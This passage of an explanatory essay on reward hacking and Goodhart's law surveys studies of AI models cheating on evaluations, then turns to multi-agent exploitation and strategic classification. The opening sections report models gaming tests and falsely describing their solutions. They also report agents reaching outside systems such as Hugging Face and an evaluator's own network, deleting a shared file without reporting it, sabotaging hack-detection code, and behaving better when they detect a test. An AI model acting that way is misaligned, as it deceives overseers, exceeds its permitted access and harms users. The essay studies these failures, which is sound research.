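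The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported its own hacking tests in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a narrower definition, counting only shortcuts to the goal that go outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule. An AI monitor reviewed each run, and every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitor misses some cases.

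When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, though AISI allows that some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. It set off a security alert but did no damage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to an evaluation.

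How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol looks unremarkable in AISI's results. But when METR, an independent evaluation organisation, gave it software tasks, it cheated more than any other public model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 also tried to cheat at very different rates, in 30.4% of Dreadnode's runs without an instruction and in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a METR programming test, as MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts.

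The newest models do much better on at least one set of tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark of ordinary tasks, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, against 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

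Faisal describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to sampling chance, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work that people give to agents.

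### Do abler systems game more?

More capable AI systems should exploit flawed objectives more, because a better optimiser finds more ways to raise its score, including ones its designers overlooked. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. In one, a self-driving car had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys on average, but the proxy was average speed. Small neural networks merged, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the car stuck on the ramp.

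Skalse and colleagues counted five of the nine cases in which optimising the proxy led to reward hacking. In some cases, a somewhat larger network abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward fell sharply. Such shifts make it harder to infer how a larger system will behave from tests on a small one.

Kouremetis and colleagues cite an early experiment by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, hacked its chess environment in 88% of runs against a stronger opponent. Older chat models such as GPT-4o didn't do so unless the researchers nudged them towards it. On Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes far more often than DeepSeek-V3.

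The 2026 studies don't support a general rule linking capability to cheating. Dreadnode found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model solved and how often it tried to cheat, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. In Gray Swan's tests, one of the strongest models available had the lowest rate.

These findings are compatible with the older ones. The 2022 experiments held the flawed proxy fixed and made the system larger, whereas commercial models differ not only in size but also in the rewards their developers used, the loopholes they closed and the training they gave against cheating. AISI similarly concludes that cheating depends on the specifics of training as well as on raw capability. A more capable model is better able to exploit a given flaw, but a developer who works at it can still produce a capable model that exploits few flaws. The low rates don't show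 whether the model has stopped looking for shortcuts or has learned when not to take them. Even the same rate of cheating would be more serious in a more capable model, because it can find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, its low cheating rate in tests would be a poor measure of how often it cheats in actual use.

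peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked for this in November 2026. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line at the start of the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after.

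The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It used a single line, which peralice chose because it seemed most likely to reveal something. Besides identifying a test, the line may have hinted at what the user wants. A model could infer from it that somebody cares about its behaviour, and respond much as it would to an instruction not to cheat. If so, Fable 5.2 has become better at following weak hints, which would be good news. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could add a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test, and another that mentions a test of something unrelated, such as speed.

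On a larger set of honeypots, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the runs that the grader marked as cheating at first looked like grader errors, because Fable described an innocent solution. That description was false, and the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had reported. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. As far as peralice could tell, Fable exploited weak graders and overstated its work about as much as Opus 5.5 did, and the large improvement was confined to the honeypots.

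Because human inspectors and AI judges both miss cheating, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but models may also find planted shortcuts easier to recognise as traps. If they do, even an accurate count of cheating in the test would underestimate cheating elsewhere.

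Anthropic measures evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity and with an AI judge that scores whether the model treats a situation as a test and whether this affects a choice it makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness does not necessarily make a model look better. MIRI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online.

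A July 2026 paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examines the motive more directly. The researchers train a model on invented documents that give it one of two opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards, then test whether its behaviour follows that belief. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026*, o3 followed its grader more and more closely over a run of reinforcement learning. Kouremetis and colleagues describe this as a shift towards graders' preferences and away from what users or developers intend.

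This matters for interpreting the low cheating rates of late 2026, because a model that seeks reward has a strong incentive to behave well where it expects a grader to punish cheating. It would do very well on such tests, but the results would be little evidence of how it behaves on a task where it expects no check. Nobody has shown that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate. The Fable experiment concerns a different developer's model, and the reward-seeking result concerns an older model. Cheating rates would be much easier to interpret if testers also published the rates for the same tasks with the signs of a test removed or made more obvious.

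### When learned cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on training tasks can also make a model misbehave in other settings. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it also began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with malicious users and concealing its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

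The researchers had made the cheating easy to learn, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training. Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

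*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a paper from outside Anthropic, describes 8,993 tasks in which the harm from cheating ranges from minor to serious. Human reviewers found that 88% of the tasks with a workable cheat functioned as intended. After fine-tuning on examples of low-harm cheating, a model cheated successfully much more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm. Copying examples teaches cheating more directly than discovering a cheat through rewards does, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training than Anthropic's.

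The 2025 experiments also tested remedies. Conventional safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop most of the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disregard what people want only when the cheating goes against its instructions.

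Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the prompt said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Like Dreadnode's baseline, that wording comes close to permission. But 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had seen nothing.

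Rejecting the cheat did not reliably prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who runs agents in teams would therefore do better to remove a detected cheat from the shared record than to leave it there with a warning.

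## Exploiting another party's objective

In a market or on a shared platform, one party can look for flaws in another party's objective and use them for its own ends. The boat that circled a lagoon for points, by contrast, exploited a flaw in its own objective, and nobody else benefited. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish exploitation by an opponent from three situations in which a proxy fails without one.

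### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy, so the regulator keeps whatever scores above some threshold on that proxy. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy contains noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

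In the *extremal* kind, selection leads to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so a formula that predicts damage from its readings will fail in the worst storms.

In the *causal* kind, the regulator intervenes instead of just selecting, and the intervention changes the relationship. A developer might use past wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but many windmills in one place will slow the wind.

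In the *adversarial* kind, an agent with different goals breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where people respond to badly designed incentives. In one story, which they say may be a legend, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The same feature can make a proxy fail in more than one of these ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the length of a language model's answers as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, which is an extremal failure. If good answers are long only because they are informative, training can produce longer answers that contain no more information, which is a causal failure.

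### Noise and heavy tails

Suppose an employer tests applicants whose true skill averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The test adds an error that is independent of skill, averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected skill of an applicant who scores $m$ is

$$100 + (m - 100)\times\frac{\text{variance of skill}}{\text{variance of skill} + \text{variance of error}}$$

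The two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. An applicant who scores 130 has an expected skill of 115, and the other 15 points of the advantage are expected to be luck. With a better test that had an error standard deviation of 5, the fraction would be 0.8 and the expected skill would be 124.

This failure does little damage. The highest scorer is still the best choice, and the employer can correct for luck by halving everyone's distance from the average. Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, although Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact proxy can avoid it. It also can't explain what happens to language models under heavy optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* scored answers with both a proxy reward model and a "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while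 the proxy score kept rising. If the proxy's error had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising too.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. In one of their examples, errors above a high level $x$ exceed it by $x/1.5$ on average. Suppose a selector keeps only options that score above 4. An option worth 1 needs an error above 3 to qualify. Such errors average 5, so the qualifying options worth 1 score 6 on average. An option worth 0 needs an error above 4, and those that qualify score about 6.7 on average. Among the options that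 qualify, a higher score therefore suggests a lower value.

As the selector raises the threshold, the average value of the chosen options first rises, then falls sharply, and ends up the same as if the selector had chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and weak when further optimisation is merely useless. They suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing less than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

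These limits would rule out most competitive hiring, but they come from cases where the error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options. In an example where both have heavy tails and the error's is heavier, selection became harmful only when the selector chose about one option in four million. Before applying the limits, an employer would need to know how both skill and test errors behave at the extremes, which test scores alone don't show.

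Extreme selection in the first example does no worse than chance as long as errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and studies a case where the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Stricter selection then pushes the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. This happens faster with a lighter tail, so a heavier tail isn't always worse. Neither paper models an opponent, but an opponent has a strong incentive to create errors that are largest where the goal is low.

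### An error that somebody wants

The employer's correction works because no kind of applicant is consistently luckier than another. Suppose a coach sells test tricks that add 20 points to a score without adding skill, and applicants of average skill buy them. They score 120 on average. The employer halves their advantage and estimates their skill at 110, when it is still 100. The employer can't detect this from the old test results, which date from before anyone was selling the tricks. If the employer finds out and changes the test, the coach has a reason to study the new one.

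An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms by adding noise, pushing a system into extreme cases or interfering with the causes of a measurement. The adversarial kind is therefore defined by who causes the failure, while the others are defined by how it happens. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original blog post, makes a similar objection and adds that "adversarial" may be too broad to be useful. Its author later more or less accepted the mixed definitions. The category is still useful because it needs a different defence. More data helps with noise, but data from before an opponent arrived can't show what the opponent will do.

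*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" to describe a model that actively manipulates the proxy reward it is optimized for. The paper cautions that its models were too weak to do this, and that the trends it measured might not hold for stronger ones.

### Five failures among several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the classification to settings with several agents, which can be people, companies or programs. Manheim defines a failure as a case where an agent could have done well, but other agents' actions lead it to harm its own results. The other agents need not intend any harm.

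*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together move a system in a direction that at least one of them didn't expect. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that priced the same biology book at a fixed multiple of the other seller's price. One program set its price just below the other seller's and the other set its price about 27% above, so each round raised both prices by about a quarter. The book eventually cost more than $23 million. Readers of the blog post that reported this suggested that a buyer could deliberately exploit such programs to get discounts.

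*Coordination failure* happens when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Manheim's example is research funding. Suppose two laboratories value each other's work and divide a fixed grant in proportion to the effort each puts into its application. Each gets half the grant whether both spend 10 days applying or both spend 40, but the longer applications take another 60 days of research time between them. If only one laboratory cuts back, it loses money to the other.

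*Adversarial optimisation* happens when an opponent understands the victim's model well enough to choose cases where the model performs badly or serves the opponent's goal. Manheim's example of planning around a known optimiser is Enron, an energy company that traded in California's electricity market around 2000. The state's grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), managed crowded power lines with a simplified model that assumed electricity followed its scheduled route, which it often doesn't. According to CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), a trader could schedule power in a loop that began and ended in the same area and be paid for relieving congestion, although no power flowed as scheduled. CAISO found about $2.8 million in payments to Enron that may have come from such loops, but could not tell how many of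 the schedules were genuine.

Manheim describes Enron's manipulation of planned maintenance as legal, but much of what the company did in California was illegal. *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2022) reports that Enron's traders submitted false information about supply and demand, and that three of the most senior ones pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

A later case in the same market shows in more detail how a company can exploit an optimiser. In 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary was selling power from old gas-fired plants that cost too much to compete. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the subsidiary's bids. For a plant's minimum output, it asked about $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the estimated cost, when market prices averaged $30 to $35. For any output above the minimum, it offered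 to pay the market $30 per megawatt-hour to take the power. One plant had a minimum of 91 megawatt-hours, so another 100 at the negative price would have brought its average price down to about $27 per megawatt-hour.

The low average helped the plants get into the next day's schedule, and the market's rules then guaranteed the full $90 for the minimum output. On the scheduled day, the company's further bids usually led CAISO to cut the plants back to that minimum, so they produced little of the cheap power. On 22 September 2010, one unit lost $34,605 at market prices but made a profit of $125,382 after receiving the guaranteed payment. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the market's software.

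*Input spoofing and filtering* gives the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it. In financial markets, a spoofer might place a large buy order, intending to cancel it. Other traders see what looks like strong demand, the price rises, and the spoofer sells. The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing a US futures market. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,160 trading days and found that spoofing harmed traders who predicted prices from the list of open orders. Larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

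A hotel can game a rating system by paying for five-star reviews, which is spoofing, or by discouraging unhappy guests from writing reviews, which is filtering. Filtering is harder to detect because every remaining review can be honest. Users can also poison the ratings that AI models learn from.

In *goal co-option*, an opponent controls something the victim runs on or relies on, such as its computer, its reward function or the labels in its training data. Manheim cites an experiment by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in which changing a limited number of training labels made a classifier much less accurate. A student who steals a teacher's password to change her own mark does something similar. Prompt injection lies between spoofing and co-option, because the planted text reaches an AI agent as ordinary input but can change what the agent is trying to do.

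### Stealing a victim's optimisation

Manheim's model of "optimization theft", adapted from his paper with Garrabrant, shows how an opponent can benefit from a victim's choices without directly controlling its own goal. The victim ranks options by the score $M_V = G_V + X$, where $G_V$ is its goal and $X$ is an irrelevant feature. The opponent sees this and tries to raise $M_O = G_O \times X$, where $G_O$ is the opponent's own goal.

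Suppose a shop's software ranks products by quality plus the glossiness of their packaging. A parts maker wants the shop to stock products that contain its parts. Let $X$ be +1 for glossy packaging and −1 for plain, and let $G_O$ be +1 for products with the maker's parts and −1 for the rest. The maker can't change which products contain its parts, but it can influence how each product is packaged.

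| Packaging ($X$) | Maker's parts ($G_O$) | What the maker pushes for ($G_O \times X$) |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy, +1 | Yes, +1 | +1 |
| Glossy, +1 | No, −1 | −1 |
| Plain, −1 | Yes, +1 | −1 |
| Plain, −1 | No, −1 | +1 |

Pushing for $G_O \times X = +1$ can help the maker even if all four combinations are equally common, when a product with +1 is as likely to lack the maker's parts as to contain them. If quality is also either +1 or −1, only products with glossy packaging can get the top score of 2. A shop that stocks only top-scoring products therefore keeps only the first two rows, where $G_O \times X$ is the same as $G_O$. If the maker gets glossy packaging for every product with its parts and plain packaging for all the others, every product the shop stocks will contain its parts, up from half, even though the total number of products with those parts hasn't changed.

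The model shows that the opponent gains but doesn't show that the victim loses. If the maker's parts are as good as anyone else's, exploiting the shop's preference for glossy packaging leaves the shop no worse off than the preference already did. The harm depends on a conflict between the two goals, which the equations don't include.

Manheim also gives a version in which $X$ follows a normal distribution with any mean $\mu$, and states that $M_O$ and $G_O$ are uncorrelated until the victim selects. This is true only if the mean is zero. When $X$ and $G_O$ are independent,

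$$\operatorname{Cov}(G_O,\; G_O \times X) = \mu \times \operatorname{Var}(G_O).$$

With a positive mean, $M_O$ is a useful proxy for the opponent's goal before the victim acts, so the opponent no longer relies entirely on the victim's selection.

### Are these failures unavoidable?

Manheim concludes that such failures are fundamental to interaction between complex agents and will certainly continue. His argument can be reconstructed in three steps:

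1. Every model of a complex system simplifies it, including its model of other agents.
2. Opponents can learn what the model leaves out.
3. Situations therefore exist in which an opponent can exploit the model.

Models clearly simplify. Manheim calculates that two players in Texas Hold'em poker can face 2.8 trillion different combinations of cards before anyone bets, and three players more than a thousand times as many. Markets and social networks are far less orderly than poker. But the claim is weaker for small, closed systems. Researchers have essentially solved a two-player version of Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and in some games a player can use a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

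A simplification also has to affect a decision before anyone can exploit it. The cleaning robot's reward ignored the kitchen but was safe until the robot could randomize its choices. This suggests that harmless simplifications are fragile but doesn't show that they are impossible.

Whether opponents can learn a model's weaknesses depends on what they can see. JPMorgan's traders knew the market's rules and received daily reports on which bids had succeeded. Researchers have also reconstructed machine-learning models by sending them queries and studying the answers. An owner can make this harder by limiting queries or keeping a rule secret. Opponents also rely on simplified models, so they may misjudge the victim. But they need only one profitable flaw, so a defender has to worry about all of them.

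Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a model's errors may all be ones that an opponent can't reach or can't gain from. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) gives conditions under which spoofing, as the paper defines it, is impossible in a simplified market with the same volume on offer at every price. Real markets are more complex, but the result shows that a simplified trading system need not be open to every form of manipulation.

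The more important objection is that an exploitable situation may not be easy to find or profitable to use. A spoofer's false order may be filled before the spoofer can cancel it. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models a manipulator who doesn't spoof if the expected loss from a filled false order is too large compared with the expected gain on the genuine order. Enron made $54,000 from congestion payments on three days in the summer of 2000 by scheduling exports of power and then cancelling them. CAISO banned the practice the day after the third. Staff at FERC, the federal regulator, concluded in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) that attempts to manipulate the western energy markets would have failed if the markets had not already been dysfunctional.

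JPMorgan's case shows the limits of fixing flawed market rules one at a time. FERC's investigators examined 12 of the company's bidding strategies, ten of which it began during the investigation. The operators of the California and Midwest electricity markets asked for five rule changes in response to its bids. In October 2010, an internal spreadsheet had projected $1.5 to $2.0 billion in profits from the California plants through 2018. The company eventually agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in alleged unjust profits, a total of $410 million, without admitting or denying the violations. The fixes didn't stop it from looking for other flaws, and the market needed people who could recognise a pattern across the bids and impose a penalty.

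Designers of complex systems should expect some exploitable flaws to remain, but they can influence how often anyone profits from them. This is a more defensible version of Manheim's conclusion, and he himself calls the failures "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". He is sceptical of some familiar remedies. A system that optimises less aggressively is less likely to exploit others, but this doesn't protect it from being exploited. Formal safety guarantees are possible for self-driving cars partly because the physics of collisions is well understood, but no comparable theory covers what a determined trader will try. Cheaper and more capable AI agents could also make more flaws worth exploiting, since a program may need only a few minutes for something that would take a trader a week.

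## Gaming a known decision rule

JPMorgan's traders could plan their bids because they knew the market's rules. People applying for a job, a loan or a school place may also know the rule used to judge them, and they can change their data to suit it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils, but parents who heard about this could fill an attic with unread books.

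### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The decision maker moves first by publishing a rule. Each applicant then decides whether to change their data, knowing the rule and how much effort or money each change would take. The decision maker wants to accept the applicants who were qualified before any changes, and the applicants want to be accepted without too much effort or expense.

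Write $f(x)=1$ if the rule accepts someone with data $x$, and $f(x)=0$ if it rejects them. If acceptance is worth 1 and changing the data from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, the applicant's best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,\big[\,f(x') - c(x,x')\,\big]$$

In words, the applicant presents whichever version of their data gives them the largest benefit after subtracting the effort and expense of changing it. An applicant whom the rule already accepts changes nothing, while a rejected applicant looks for the change that would get them accepted with the least effort and expense, and makes it if acceptance is worth that much to them.

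Suppose an employer gives a test marked in whole points, and applicants whose honest score is 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 and each faked point costs 0.5, so anyone can gain up to two points. Two faked points cost exactly as much as acceptance is worth, and the example assumes that applicants who would break even go ahead. (Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put, in which case nobody would fake more than one point.)

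If the employer sets the bar at 50, applicants with 48 and 49 fake their way in. If it raises the bar to 52, an applicant with 49 gives up, because the three extra points would cost 1.5. Applicants with 50 and 51 can still reach 52, so the employer once again accepts everyone who is qualified and nobody else. But applicants with 50 and 51 now have to pay to fake, even though their honest scores were good enough. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) uses a similar example with a lower cost per point, and calls what qualified applicants spend this way the "cost of strategy".

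Finding the right bar is harder when applicants can change many things at once. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where the applicant starts and ends, as with the price of extra books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even a good approximation is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using estimates of what each change would cost a spammer. Removing the link to a malicious site, for instance, is costly because it defeats the purpose of the message. The method classified reviews more accurately than a standard one, even when there was little simulated gaming and the cost estimates were inaccurate.

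### The burden on qualified applicants

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what such rules cost the people they ought to accept. The *social burden* of a rule is

$$\mathcal{B}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; \text{qualified}\Big]$$

This is the least that a qualified applicant would have to pay to get in, averaged over all qualified applicants. It includes those who find the price too high and give up. If ten people apply with each honest score from 45 to 54, half of the 100 applicants are qualified, and the employer's options look like this:

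| Bar | Honest scores of those who fake | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 and 49 | 20 | 0 |
| 51 | 49 and 50 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 52 | 50 and 51 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 53 | 51 and 52 | 10 | 0.6 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever it takes more effort or money to look more qualified. A decision maker who becomes more accurate by anticipating faking always increases the social burden. Raising the bar past the most accurate point reduces accuracy and increases the burden further, so the reasonable choices here run from 50 to 52.

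Milli and colleagues argue that decision makers should often set a lower threshold than the most accurate one, which earlier researchers had mostly aimed for. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need help may find it very hard to meet extra requirements, but false claims use up scarce aid, so an aid organisation might choose an intermediate threshold. Applicants also need time to learn how a new rule works. Self-published romance authors, for instance, worked out how to game Amazon's recommendations by swapping information in private chat groups. A decision maker who expects applicants to learn gradually could raise the threshold gradually too.

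An employer who doesn't anticipate faking may still raise the bar by retraining on new data. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. With a bar of 50, ten qualified people and 20 fakers present a score of exactly 50, so retraining moves the bar to 51. Then 20 qualified people and ten fakers present exactly 51. The employer makes fewer mistakes by accepting this group than by rejecting it, so the bar stays at 51 and ten wrong decisions remain. Milli and colleagues show that a range of bars can be stable under retraining, and that the highest of them is the most accurate but also places the heaviest burden on qualified applicants.

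### When faking costs one group more

Wealthier applicants can often pay for coaching or retake a test, while others can't. Suppose a faked point costs 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B, so that members of A can gain two points and members of B only one. A bar of 52 classifies everyone in A correctly, but it rejects qualified members of B whose true score is 50. Lowering the bar to 51 fixes the errors in B but admits unqualified members of A whose true score is 49.

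Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds however the decision maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. As long as both groups face the same rule, all wrong acceptances are in the group that can fake more easily, and all wrong rejections are in the other. A separate bar for each group would solve the problem in the example, but a decision maker usually can't treat people differently by group, especially where the law protects the group. The higher bar also widens the gap in burden. At 51, the burden is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and at 52 it is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B.

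Hu and colleagues found cases in which trying to help group B by paying part of its costs leaves both groups worse off. In the example, suppose B is the larger group, so the employer starts with a bar of 51. The employer then offers to pay half of B's costs. A point now costs everyone 0.5, so the employer can raise the bar to 52 without making any mistakes. Applicants with 51 in either group used to get in for nothing and now pay 0.5. Those with 50 in group A pay 1 instead of 0.5. Those with 50 in group B still pay 1, because they now need two points at half price instead of one at full price. Only the employer gains, and only if the extra accuracy is worth the subsidy.

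Guarding against gaming can burden one group more than another, even if raising a score is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raised its score cutoff to guard against gaming would therefore demand more, on average, from creditworthy Black applicants than from creditworthy white ones. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard they are to raise, and the data don't show how many borrowers try.

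### Effort that makes applicants better

So far, applicants have gained extra points without becoming more qualified. If they could earn those points by learning something the job requires, a bar of 50 would lead applicants who score 48 and 49 to become qualified. The employer would make no mistakes and would have no reason to raise the bar. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask which rules lead people to spend their effort in ways the decision maker wants.

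Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the final grade most. If the test and homework each count for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. In this simple version, study raises the grade most whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it, because study improves both scores, although it isn't the fastest way to improve either.

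No weighting can save study if an hour of it adds only 1 point to each score. The student can match that with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and has 20 minutes left to gain more. The teacher can make study the best choice only if

$$\frac{\text{test points from study}}{\text{test points from cheating}} + \frac{\text{homework points from study}}{\text{homework points from copying}} \;\ge\; 1,$$

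where all the points are per hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of activities and scores. They also prove that if any rule that never punishes a higher score can bring about the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the scores can do it too. A teacher for whom no weighting works therefore won't succeed with a cleverer formula. It would be more useful to make cheating slower or add an oral exam.

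The teacher in this example knows what each activity does to each score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing a rule that encourages improvement always requires knowledge of this kind. Let $Y$ be an applicant's true quality. They define the improvement that a rule brings about as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \text{ after applicants respond to } f\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y\,\big].$$

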